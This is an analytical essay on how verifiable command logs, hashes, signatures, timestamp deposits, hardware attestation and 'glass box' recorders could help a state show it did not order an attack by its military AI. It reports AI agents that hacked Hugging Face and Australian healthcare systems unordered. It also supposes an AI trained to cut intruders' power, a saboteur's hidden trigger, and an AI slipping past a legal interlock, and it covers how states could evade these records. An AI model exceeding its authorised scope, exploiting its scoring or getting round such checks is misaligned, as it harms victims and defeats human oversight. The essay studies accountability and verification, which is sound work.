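# Verifiable command records as evidence that a state did not order an AI attack

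## What a state must show when it says "we did not order it"

A command record is a log of every instruction, permission and other input that a military AI system receives, with times and senders. If the system attacks another country and the government operating it says that nobody gave the order, the log is an obvious place to look for proof. Cryptography can make later changes to the log easy to detect, and the accused government could disclose it to help clear itself. No government has announced that it keeps records for this purpose, so anyone judging the idea has to rely on proposals, related technology and comparable disclosures.

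In a hypothetical case, a cyber-defence AI run by State A's armed forces disables part of State B's power grid at 02:14. State B traces the intrusion to State A's military network. State A admits the system is its own but says nobody ordered the attack. State B's government has a few hours to decide whether to hit back.

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, described this problem to Channel 4 News in September 2026, after OpenAI agents had hacked into Australia's healthcare system. She said that if a US agent hacked a Chinese target next, or the reverse, each government would need a way to convince the other that "it's our AI agents autonomously doing this hacking". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worried that people would not know whether they were seeing a faulty model "or some deliberate action". US and Chinese officials have discussed a notification system, but a hotline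 would only transmit a denial, not prove it. An attack by a Chinese agent on a US target has also become less hypothetical. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes agents on Tencent's cloud that probed protected systems at a map service, although that service was Chinese.

Commentators already disagree about how a government would behave in those few hours. *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, a NonZero newsletter essay of July 2026, imagines a non-state group's hacking agent taking down part of the US grid and a president blaming China and retaliating. The Economist's Washington bureau chief replied that such a misattribution is unlikely and that retaliation usually stays limited. The essay answers that this assumes a leader who waits for evidence and listens to it. State B has a different problem. It has already found the right machine, but more forensic work on its own network will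 not tell it whether somebody in State A wanted the blackout.

### Whose system, whose order, whose responsibility

The accusation "State A attacked us" combines three questions: whose system it was, whether anybody ordered the attack, and who is responsible. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin separates attribution to a machine, to the person who started the intrusion, and to the party ultimately to blame, and warns that knowing one does not necessarily reveal the next. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions for autonomous cyber weapons. They ask which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and hold that a finding on one question does not entail a finding on another.

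One of their cases is NotPetya, malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries in 2017. They treat the 2020 US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers as settling whose system it was. Forensics on the victim's side answered that question, but the chain of authority behind the malware's spread beyond Ukraine, which command records would address, remains undocumented.

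A state can be responsible for an attack it did not order. Article 4 of the international rules on state responsibility attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state. Malik and colleagues conclude that when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the action. State A is therefore responsible for the attack on the grid even if its command record is perfect. An individual commander may also be liable without having given an order, because Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers commanders who knew or should have known of crimes and failed to act. The absence of an order could still change how State B interprets the event, and therefore whether it demands compensation or uses force.

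The accused state bears the burden of proof, since states generally answer for their armed forces. Lin imagines that a ship of the fictional Elbonian navy fires a missile that damages a US Navy ship in peacetime, and that Elbonia blames a rogue captain. To support this claim, Elbonia could punish the captain, let the United States interview the crew, apologise, pay reparations, show the captain's orders, or share the ship's message traffic and bridge recordings. Lin thinks some combination of these might be enough.

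Some items on that list don't apply well to an AI. State A has no captain to put on trial, and an interview with the model would be strange testimony. The orders and message traffic still apply, and they are roughly what a command record would contain.

### Hashes, signatures, deposits and attestation

State A could hand over a text file of the instructions it gave on the night of the attack, but State B could object that the file might be fabricated. Several techniques make that objection harder to sustain.

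A hash is a short code that a fixed procedure, called a hash function, computes from data. *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists two properties of an approved hash function: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, or two different inputs that produce the same code. To check a file, one recomputes its hash and compares it with the original. Suppose the hash of the log entry "23:05, watch officer: strike back at any intruder" begins with 7b1e. If somebody later softens "strike back at" to "block", the new hash will begin with something unrelated, say c904, and anyone who kept the first hash will see that the text has changed. State B could hold the first hash for months without being able to read the officer's words from it.

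A hash does not show who wrote an entry, so the officer also needs a digital signature. This is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the watch officer signs the 23:05 entry, State B, a court or a newspaper can confirm that the officer's key signed exactly those words. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* notes that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily deny it later.

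Military links could instead use a message authentication code, which both sender and receiver can compute from a secret key they share. Suppose headquarters and the unit that operates the cyber-defence AI share such a key. When an instruction arrives with a valid code, the unit knows that headquarters wrote it, because only the two of them hold the key and the unit did not write it itself. State B cannot tell which of them wrote the instruction, since either could have made the code. Giving State B the key to check the code would not help, because State B could then make codes as well.

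Arms-control engineers worked on this difficulty decades ago. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a 1988 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes how two parties who each assume the other is deceitful, along with outside arbiters, could all trust the same monitoring data. The method combines two or more private authentication channels, so each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed, and all of them would have to collude to forge data undetectably. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended public-key methods, which include digital signatures, for treaties with many members.

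The 1988 paper calls its solution complete, but the solution assumes that a trustworthy source of data already exists and that the only way to cheat is to manipulate the data. A sensor at an agreed site may come close to meeting these assumptions, but a log of orders inside State A's own headquarters does not, because an officer can give an order that is never logged.

Signatures make it hard for State A to disown an order that its officer signed, but they do much less to show that State A did not order the attack. State A controls its officers' keys, so at 06:00 the next morning it could sign a harmless record of the night's orders and enter "23:05" as the time.

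The outside deposit guards against back-dating. Soon after making the record, State A lodges a hash of it with a party it does not control, such as a notary in neutral State C. Suppose it does so every hour. The 02:00 deposit commits State A to every entry up to 02:00. When State A discloses the record at 09:00, the notary recomputes the hash and compares it with the deposited one. The notary does not need to see the orders before then. With hourly deposits, however, State A can still rewrite the entries between 02:00 and the attack at 02:14 until the 03:00 deposit, and those are the entries State B cares about most. Hash-linked logs and trusted timestamping are both old techniques. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed permissions for AI agents, builds on them and notes that "qualified" electronic timestamps carry a legal presumption of integrity in EU member states. State B would not be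 obliged to adopt that presumption.

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software or model it is running. One common form uses the Trusted Platform Module, which NIST describes as a cryptographic component that can measure and report the state of the computer around it. In the invented case, a chip in State A's server might sign a statement that the server was running version 12 of the defence model at 02:14. State B could then check that against the version State A names, and would have some grounds for ruling out that an attack model had been secretly swapped in.

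For military systems, this is still a suggestion. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that states may want to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls verifying a drone's configuration one of the more speculative uses of the hardware it proposes. NIST's guideline warns that misbehaviour in such trusted components may go undetected, which matters a good deal if State A built the chip.

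### Why an order is easier to prove than its absence

Suppose that State A's log contains a signed, timestamped instruction to take down a substation in State B. If the entry is genuine, it proves that an order was given, whatever else the log contains. No single entry can prove that State A did not order the attack. Ten thousand entries that never mention State B's grid are consistent with nobody having ordered it, but also with a colonel having ordered it by telephone.

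Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a version of this for companies that make claims about their agents. If two possible histories leave identical records but the claim is true in only one of them, any rule that uses only those records must return the same verdict for both. A rule that never errs must therefore return "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains (logs in which each entry includes the hash of the one before) do not solve this problem, because every signed entry remains valid even if an event was never recorded.

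In Zhao's model, the audited party may omit entries but never invents them. State B would be unlikely to accept that assumption about State A.

State A also holds the files. An incriminating entry would easily prove that it ordered the attack, but State A can withhold that entry. State A wants to prove that it gave no order, which is harder. State B knows this, and will reasonably discount a clean log if it has no way to check whether entries are missing.

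### The denial as six premises

"Nobody ordered it" is also too vague to check. Zhao calls a claim auditable only when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In Zhao's example, a firm says that a person approves every external email. The auditable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a named policy. State A would likewise have to say whose instructions count, how far back the records go, which logs it relies on and who writes them, and what wording would amount to an order. The denial then rests on six premises.

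1. The record is genuine: nobody altered or invented its entries after the event. If this fails, State A may have composed the record after the attack, and it is worth no more than the bare denial.
2. No order is missing from it. If this fails, every entry may be authentic while the order went by telephone or over a second network.
3. Nothing in it amounts to an order. If this fails, State A has disclosed the proof against itself, perhaps in the form of a broad permission that it gave weeks earlier.
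4. The record explains the AI's act without an order. If this fails, State B is looking at an attack with no visible cause, and a hidden order remains a natural guess.
5. The disclosure is fair. If this fails, State B has seen the pages that State A chose, and the order may be on the others.
6. The rival has reason to believe all this. If this fails, the denial can be true and well documented, and State B may retaliate anyway.

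A genuine, complete record that contains no orders would be enough to establish that nobody gave one, and State A would not also need to explain the attack. But State A will struggle to prove directly that its record is complete, so an explanation is useful as supporting evidence. If a fault in the model and the recorded inputs together account for the attack, there is less reason to suspect a hidden order. A hidden order is still possible, because an officer can order something that the system would have done anyway.

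Fair disclosure and the rival's belief decide whether State B can learn the truth in time, though they have no bearing on whether State A gave an order. There is some evidence that a rival country will repeat a finding that no one ordered an attack. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* covers the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI and two outside research groups published their reports, a newspaper of China's science ministry reported that no human had directly instructed the agents to attack. But the victim was an American company, and a government whose own grid was down would have far more reason to doubt the same claim.

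## What counts as ordering an AI system to attack

Whether State A's denial is true can depend on what "order" means. Under a narrow definition, only an instruction that names the target counts as an order. State A would prefer this definition, because a system built to choose its own targets rarely receives such an instruction. State B would prefer a wide definition, under which switching the system on counts as ordering everything it then does.

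A more useful definition lies between these. State A ordered the attack if a person with authority over the system gave it an instruction or permission that covered the attack, at any time and by any channel. That person need not have known where or when the attack would happen.

Official US definitions are of limited help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on military and intelligence AI, defines the chain of command as the designated people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Read literally, that leaves out the officers State B wants to know about, who pass down an unlawful order to attack. The Pentagon also has the term "unintended engagement", which a 2012 definition, since replaced but quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, applies to damage to people or objects that operators "did not intend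 to be the targets". A log can't settle whether that definition applies, because it records only what the operators told the system and not what they intended.

The seven versions of the blackout below all assume a log that runs from the previous evening to the attack at 02:14, with every entry genuine and none missing.

### Explicit orders and standing authority

Suppose that at 01:50 a colonel tells the system to disable a named substation in State B. The log contains the instruction, and the denial is false. If a perfect log contains no such instruction, nobody gave one that night, so a clean log is stronger evidence against this accusation than against any other.

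Standing authority is permission given in advance that lets a system act later without a new order. Suppose that three weeks before the blackout, State A's cyber commander authorised the AI to disable any network from which intruders were entering military systems. On the night of the blackout, intruders came in through a network belonging to State B's grid operator, and the AI disabled it. The log contains the intrusion and the AI's response, but no instruction from anybody. State A's claim that it did not order the attack is true only in the sense that nobody picked this target, because State A had already decided to attack any network that met the commander's criteria.

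Some physical weapons may already work this way. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a June 2026 report that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled drones to find and attack targets without a communications link. In July, a Russian drone that apparently had no antenna killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. A log of messages sent to that drone in flight would be empty, but this would not be evidence that Russia had not ordered an attack, because somebody launched the drone.

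Malik and colleagues call the gap between authorising an attack and carrying it out "temporal displacement", and point out that it lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did. They look instead for a deployment-authorisation record, which identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system and the limits they set. Such records rarely become public. There is strong technical evidence of who built Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, but they know of no public record of who authorised its use. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues similarly from military ethics that a commander who authorises a system to hit certain kinds of target within set limits delegates the attack's execution but remains responsible for it. As people have less time to react, he argues, that responsibility moves to the earlier work of writing rules,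 constraints and authorisations.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes giving this kind of authority through an advance control directive, a document that would set out before deployment what an autonomous system may and may not do while no human can intervene. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients decide which treatments they would accept once they can no longer choose for themselves. The commander would work with the system in training and simulation before signing. Simulations of a fast system, such as a cyber countermeasure, would run slowly enough for a person to think through each decision.

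State B could learn as much from these preparations as from the directive's wording. Devitt notes that a medical directive carries more legal weight if the patient had sustained conversations with experts, and that misleading or insufficient information undermines it. If State A's commander watched a simulation in which the AI blacked out a foreign city and still signed the directive, the commander accepted that risk. If the simulations covered only State A's own networks, the commander may not have realised how far the permission extended.

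Devitt concedes that the medical precedent is also discouraging. Much evidence shows that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways nobody planned for. Devitt replies that engineers can limit a machine, and that an autonomous system will not be able to deviate from an authorised set of actions. This is hard to accept for AI agents after the Hugging Face attack. A signed directive is good evidence of what State A allowed, but weaker evidence of what its system would do.

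The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks.

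These senior approvals apply to a weapon system, not to each attack it makes. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which set out when the military may use force. If an American weapon attacked without a fresh order, the approval file would show that senior officials had accepted a weapon able to select targets, and the rules of engagement would show what it was allowed to hit. A log of the night might contain neither document. If State A were the United States, its cyber-defence AI would not need these approvals, because the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities.

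The policy may be about to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the White House memorandum to 5 June 2026. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. Press coverage up to early December does not seem to mention a new version, though the Pentagon may have issued one. If the directive is revised every year, an accused state would also have to show which version applied when its commander gave the permission.

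### Broad goals, unanswered warnings and training

The watch officer's 23:05 entry in the earlier example, "strike back at any intruder", gave permission to attack. Suppose it had instead said "stop the intrusion", and the AI did this by cutting power to the intruders' machines. The log would contain the officer's instruction but no mention of State B's grid. Whether State A ordered the attack would depend on what else it had told the system. If it had barred the AI from acting outside State A's networks, the AI disobeyed and State A's denial is true. If it had set no limits, a human unit given the same instruction might reasonably have hit back too, and State A could not convincingly claim that the attack exceeded its instructions.

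Armed forces have good reasons to give broad goals. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where the British came close to disaster using a detailed, phased plan instead of "mission orders", which leave the method to the subordinate. But a human subordinate usually has some idea of what the commander would not want. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that with advanced AI, enforcing what agents must not do will be far harder than directing them towards a task. State A's record therefore needs to contain its prohibitions and show that the AI received them. A prohibition in a manual that nobody gave to the AI is evidence of what the officers wanted, but it was not part of the AI's instructions.

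Suppose next that State A did set limits, and that at 01:31 its monitoring software sent the duty commander the alert "Activity outside authorised network." The log shows no reply by 02:14. Nobody instructed the AI to attack, so the denial is literally true, but whether the silence counted as approval depends on a rule that State A set earlier. If the AI needed a person's approval to continue, it broke the rule. If it could continue unless a person objected, the commander could approve the attack by doing nothing.

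Militaries may come to rely more on systems that continue unless somebody objects. A US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Directive 3000.09 is stricter for the weapons it covers. If a weapon cannot keep an engagement within the time, area and other limits commanders intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

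It also matters whether anybody saw the alert. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress. Of ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, given that the Pentagon has more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, an unanswered alert may only mean that nobody was watching. Devitt describes a different failure, in which people who cannot keep up with a fast system avoid intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, to escape blame. A commander who waited after opening the alert made a choice, unlike one who never received it, so the log should show when the alert arrived and who opened it.

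Training can also make an attack likely without anybody instructing the AI to attack. Suppose State A trained its AI in exercises that scored it on how quickly it ended an intrusion, and the quickest way was to cut the intruder's power. When a real intrusion occurred, the AI cut the power. The log contains the intrusion and the blackout, but no instruction to attack. If the trainers wanted this behaviour, they gave permission through the training, and State A's denial is false. If they wrote a careless scoring rule and never checked how the AI was winning, State A was negligent but did not order the attack. The log would be the same in both cases, and also if a saboteur had planted a hidden trigger in the model.

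The training instructions, scoring rules and test results are the evidence that can separate these explanations. Some of these records should exist, because Directive 3000.09 requires testing for the weapons it covers, and a new senior review when changes to a weapon's algorithms or intended targets take it outside what officials approved. Systems that keep learning after deployment are harder to document. Homeland Security News Wire points out that such a system may behave differently from the version that testers certified, and that an enemy can manipulate the data it learns from. State A would have to keep every update to the system, along with the data behind it.

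Filler argues that leaders should take responsibility for foreseeable harm "rather than treating emergent behavior as exculpatory", where emergent behaviour means conduct that nobody programmed. This seems right as a view about responsibility. But State B also has to judge whether State A is likely to attack again on purpose, and a deliberate training rule is much stronger evidence of that than a careless one.

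Relying on the night's log would also give governments a way to avoid blame. If State B treated a log with no attack order as proof of innocence, a government that wanted to attack could grant its AI loose standing authority in spring, or train it to retaliate, and then give no orders on the night. Filler describes a related temptation for senior leaders, who may claim they had too little knowledge or control and so shift the blame to their subordinates.

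### Rogue officers and stolen keys

Suppose the log does contain the colonel's 01:50 order to disable the substation, but the colonel had no authority to give it. "We did not order it" is then true if "we" means the government and false if it means the armed forces. To support even the narrower claim that the government did not order the attack, State A needs the delegation in force that night, the document setting out who may direct the system and for what purposes. If the delegation restricts colonels to defensive measures inside State A's own networks, and the log contains no approval from above, the colonel exceeded the authority it granted.

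State B may suspect that the colonel is a scapegoat, because a minister could have approved the attack in conversation and the delegation would look the same. The remedies Lin suggested for the rogue ship's captain are useful here too, since there is a person for State A to punish and for State B to interview. State B should also ask why the system accepted an order from someone the delegation excluded. If the software did not enforce the delegation, other officers may have been ignoring it too.

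In the last version, an intruder steals the colonel's signing key and uses it to send the 01:50 order. State A's denial is true, but its complete and genuine log contains an order validly signed with the colonel's key. The log is therefore evidence against an innocent state, because a signature identifies the key and not the person who used it. State A would have to rely on other records, such as where the colonel was, which machine sent the order and who had access to the key. Its explanation would be fairly persuasive if it had reported the theft to an outsider at midnight, before the order was sent. If it first mentioned the theft at 06:00, State B would reasonably reply that a guilty government would tell the same story.

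None of this does much to reduce State A's responsibility under international law. Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ is still the state's act when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided that it was acting in its official capacity. State A is therefore responsible for the blackout whether a minister or the colonel gave the order. Article 7 does not cover an intruder's use of the stolen key, because the intruder is not an organ of State A, but State B could still complain that State A failed to secure a dangerous system. The record can matter more for individual commanders. Malik and colleagues cite the Blaškić case, in which the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that a superior is liable only if he had information giving notice of offences, and that knowing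 of some risk was not enough. The 01:31 alert might count as such information, and the Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader. For State A itself, the record is mainly relevant to intent, which affects how State B responds.

### Records to keep besides the night's log

State A would need several other records, most of which it would have to create well before any attack.

| Record | What it should contain | What it helps State B judge |
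|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement and standing authority | Criteria for acting, prohibitions, the version in force, proof that the system received them | Whether State A had allowed the attack |
| Preparation of the authority | Simulations and expert advice that the commander saw before signing | Whether the commander foresaw an attack like this one |
| Delegations | Who may direct the system, for which actions and between which dates | Whether the person who gave an order had the power to give it |
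| Training instructions | Scoring rules, test results, approvals and later updates | Whether State A trained the system to attack |
| Alerts and replies | Time of delivery, who opened each alert, the rule for unanswered ones | Whether commanders knowingly let the system continue |
| Key custody | Who held each signing key, and any report of loss | Whether an officer or an intruder sent a signed order |

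State A should lodge a hash of each document with the notary in State C when it creates the document, so that State B can rule out back-dating. State A could still cheat by lodging hashes of both a strict rulebook and a loose one, then disclosing only the strict one. Each deposit should therefore include a plain statement of which earlier version it replaces.

A parliament could hold some of this information too. Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber system, and include the scope of its targets and any foreseeable collateral effects. State A's military would find it harder to rewrite a file that the committee already held, though State B might not trust a committee of State A's own politicians. The proposal would also need new law almost everywhere, since at most one of the six democratic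 oversight bodies they scored could lawfully receive such a notification today. It also exempts purely defensive tools, and State A would describe the AI that caused the blackout as purely defensive.

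## Proposed designs for secure command records

To keep the listed records, State A needs equipment that makes them as events happen and stores their hashes where State A cannot alter them. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) sketches such equipment for armed drones and other remotely operated weapons. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) restates the scheme with some changes.

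Gubrud and Altmann proposed enforcing a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision by checking, after a given attack, that a human had commanded it. Inspecting the weapons in advance would not work, because the same drone can attack under remote control or under its own computer, and the difference may only be in the software. A state could pass an inspection and upload autonomous software the next day.

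State A has the opposite problem, since it wants to show that no human ordered the attack. The scheme is still the most developed one available, and State A could reuse most of its parts.

### How the scheme records a human command

Suppose State A flies an armed drone by remote control, and the operator fires a missile at 14:03. The console records what the operator saw, including video, and the commands the operator gave. A separate camera films the operator's hands on the controls. The record also contains codes that identify an accountable operator and an accountable commander, who may be the same person. Each might carry their code in a physical key that the weapon needs in order to work.

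The console takes a slice of this data stream that starts just before the operator selects the target and ends with the command to attack. In Altmann's 2024 version, the slice runs until shortly after the command. State A keeps the slice as the main record of the attack.

A recorder at the console then stores a hash of the slice and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier". They call the recorder a glass box because, unlike with a black box, outsiders would know its hardware and software. Once the hash is in the glass box, State A can't substitute footage of a more careful operator.

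A second glass box sits on the drone. It detects the launch by itself, through a signal from the weapon, or both, and stores the time with a hash of the drone's data. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its identifier to the drone, and the drone's glass box stores that too. The evidence might show a command at 14:03:07, a launch at 14:03:09 and the identifier's arrival at 14:03:10.

Inspectors would check that the command came before the launch, since a later command could not have caused it. The two clocks must agree to within two seconds, or inspectors cannot be sure which event came first. The identifier on the drone shows that the drone was in contact with that console. Neither the timing nor the contact proves that the operator made the decision. State A could have an operator press the button whenever the drone's computer was about to fire, and the times would look the same.

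A treaty organisation collects the identifiers during periodic inspections and checks that the glass boxes work and that State A has installed them properly. Altmann adds a faster method, in which consoles send their codes to a national server and the organisation downloads them over a secure channel. Anyone who broke into the organisation's database would find hashes and times but no footage or orders.

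The organisation can later ask for the original slice and check it against the hash. It might choose attacks at random or pick suspicious ones, such as those in which a weapon reacted faster than a human could, or a swarm split into more groups than the state's operators could plausibly have controlled. Altmann expects a delay of months, but probably not much more than a year, so that the data no longer matter to the fighting. In the 2013 version, the state could then reveal selected details to an inquiry instead of the whole record.

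A drone that explodes on its target would destroy its own glass box. For such weapons, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before it attacks, and that the station compute and store both hashes. All the evidence is then in a building that State A controls, so the drone's record does little to verify the console's. If the radio link fails before the attack, the drone's data never arrive. Altmann accepts that the rules for these weapons still need work.

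He thinks the scheme would be cheap. Armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, so they would only have to add the hashing software, the glass boxes and a way to read them out. But in 2024, eleven years after the first paper, he was still calling for basic development and testing, and wrote that the possibility of cheating and the countermeasures "need to be studied systematically".

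Altmann also overstates what the hash can do when he suggests it can ensure that the data a state hands over are "correct and complete". The hash will still match if the camera was pointing at the wall or the order came by telephone.

### What a missing identifier would mean

Suppose State A's drone destroys a radar station in State B at 02:14, and State A says nobody ordered the attack. The drone's glass box recorded a launch at 02:14:09. Neither the drone nor any of State A's consoles holds an identifier from that night.

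If every console that could command the drone had a working glass box, the absence of a recorded command means that nobody ordered this attack from a console. That is evidence for State A, and better evidence than a clean log State A wrote itself. But the command would also be missing from the record if an officer had used an unregistered console or disconnected the recorder, or if the drone was acting on standing authority granted three weeks earlier. In the case of standing authority, the equipment would have worked correctly, because the scheme records only commands to attack particular targets.

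Investigators would have to look at both glass boxes, because the console sends its identifier only after the attack. If the link failed at 02:14:10, the drone would have no identifier even though an operator had fired the missile. The identifier would still be on the console.

Under the ban that Gubrud and Altmann propose, the gap also counts against State A. Each state would have to ensure that a human selects every target of its robotic weapons and decides to attack it, with narrow exceptions for defences against threats such as incoming missiles. To show that it did not order the attack, State A would therefore have to produce evidence that it had broken the treaty. It would probably accept that, since an accidental breach would damage its reputation less than a deliberate attack. State B might find the denial slightly more credible because it includes a damaging admission. But a government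 that had ordered the attack would make the same admission if the penalty for a breach were much smaller than the penalty for an attack.

The bigger difficulty is that State A can cheat more easily when it uses the scheme in reverse, to show that it did not order an attack. It can disguise a human attack as an autonomous one just by keeping the order away from the recorder. To disguise an autonomous attack as a human one, it would have to stage a convincing video, hash it and get the time of a command into the glass box before the weapon fires. The hash, the clocks and the camera on the operator's hands all make this harder.

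Gubrud and Altmann list "refuting spurious allegations of noncompliance" as a benefit for participating states. They mean the allegation that a weapon attacked without a human decision, but State A wants to prove that this is what happened.

### What State A would have to add

First, the recorder would have to run all the time. In the original scheme an attack command triggers the record, so without a command the console doesn't hash anything and State A may not keep the footage. An exculpatory version could hash everything at the console once a minute, including minutes in which nobody touches the controls, and number the hashes. State A could then show footage of the operator sitting idle at 02:13. If the numbers jumped from 133 to 135, State B would know that a minute was missing.

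Continuous numbering would also help with a weakness that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises about drones. If a device can verify a commitment but not enforce it, a state could stop the verification at any moment. Numbered hashes would show when State A had switched off the recorder, though not what it did afterwards.

Standing authority, mission plans and software updates would also have to go through the recorder when State A issues them.

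Glass boxes only observe, so the weapon itself would need to reject orders that bypass them. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling civilian AI agents, requires every action with an outside effect to match an earlier authorisation, although an authorisation need not lead to an action. If the drone's launch circuit enforced this rule, an officer at an unregistered console could not fire the missile. A launch with no authorisation would then point to a fault or sabotage, which State A could investigate. *Faramesh* logs authorisations but not their effects, so State A would still need the glass box on the drone to record launches.

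The drone's glass box would also give State B a second record to compare with the console's. Zhao requires something similar of a company that says its logs are complete and tamper-proof. An outside party must hold a checkpoint, and the company must test the logs for completeness against a record that the AI agent does not write. Even then, the company cannot claim anything about events that the second record does not cover. A launch sensor, for example, can't detect a conversation between a minister and a colonel.

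State B also needs the evidence much sooner than a treaty inspector does. On the morning after the attack, the hashes might still be in glass boxes on State A's bases, waiting for the next inspection. To provide evidence in time, State A would have to send out the hashes every few minutes and be ready to release the original data within hours, while the data were still militarily sensitive. Altmann's delay of several months is meant to prevent such early disclosure.

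State A could do this even without a ban. Altmann suggests that before any treaty, states could use the scheme to build confidence, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes and confirming that recordings are authentic. The notary in State C has a similar role. If there were no ban, State A could also say that its weapon had acted alone without admitting to a violation.

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme needs a further change to cover the blackout in State B, because there was no missile launch to detect and perhaps no operator to film. One glass box might hash the AI's outgoing traffic where State A's military network connects to the outside world, and another might hash everything that goes into the model. This part would be new, because the scheme was not designed for cyber weapons.

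### Later designs

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a system for tying AI agents to legal rules and to the people responsible for them. In its military version, officers write rules of engagement and mission plans partly as executable code. Before the AI acts, a component called the legal interlock checks the planned action against this code and allows it, denies it or refers it to a named commander.

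The Defense AI Profile is a logging format for AI that recommends military targets. *Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI* (Kamimura, 2026) presents it as a "Conceptual Draft" with sample code. The specification is unreviewed, and Kamimura founded the organisation that developed it.

*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) sets out more general advice from the US National Security Commission on AI, which recommended that national security agencies build "auditable" and "traceable" AI systems. An auditable system produces information at each stage of its life that shows whether it complies with policy, standards or regulations. A traceable system lets people understand the technology, how developers built it and how operators use it. The Commission also advised documenting how a system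 trades one goal against another. State A would need such a document to show that it had not trained its AI to end intrusions whatever the consequences.

| Design | What it records | Who holds the keys and hashes | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud and Altmann | Console data around each attack command, and the time of each launch | Operator and commander hold identity keys; a treaty body holds the hashes | The treaty body, months later |
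| Blycha and colleagues | The version of the rules, the verdict and a hash of the input for each act the rules cover; approvals by named officers | The country's own registry and defence systems | Official inquiries; allies can check an agent's authority |
| Kamimura | AI recommendations, human decisions and weapon releases | In the sample code, one program holds the signing key; outsiders can hold a hash of the whole log | Outsiders can check the hash; people with clearance can read the entries |
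| Horvitz and colleagues | Information about the system at each stage of its life | The definitions name nobody | Whoever checks compliance with policy, standards or regulations |

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture would fill the largest gap in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme by recording the standing rules behind each act. It would also work without a radio link. In a fictional exercise, a search-and-rescue drone loses contact in the mountains, checks each manoeuvre against rules it received before take-off, and sends its records when the link is restored.

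Suppose State A's cyber-defence AI had such an interlock on the night of the blackout. If the log records "allow", State A's own rules permitted the attack, and its denial is false unless the interlock misapplied them. A "deny" entry is the best State A could hope for because it shows that its rules forbade the attack, but State A must then explain how the AI got past a device meant to stop it. If the log contains no verdict, the AI acted through a route the interlock did not control, and the log provides no more evidence about an order than the missing identifier did.

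Tighter human control can make a state's claim that it did not order an attack harder to believe. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes a workflow in which models produce only analysis, and only authorised people can turn it into an operational decision. Full logs support later investigations. If State A had told the world that its systems worked this way, State B would reasonably assume that a person had ordered any attack by those systems.

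Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They also list a formal threat model and real-world tests as open questions, so nobody yet knows how well the interlock would resist an AI or an officer trying to bypass it.

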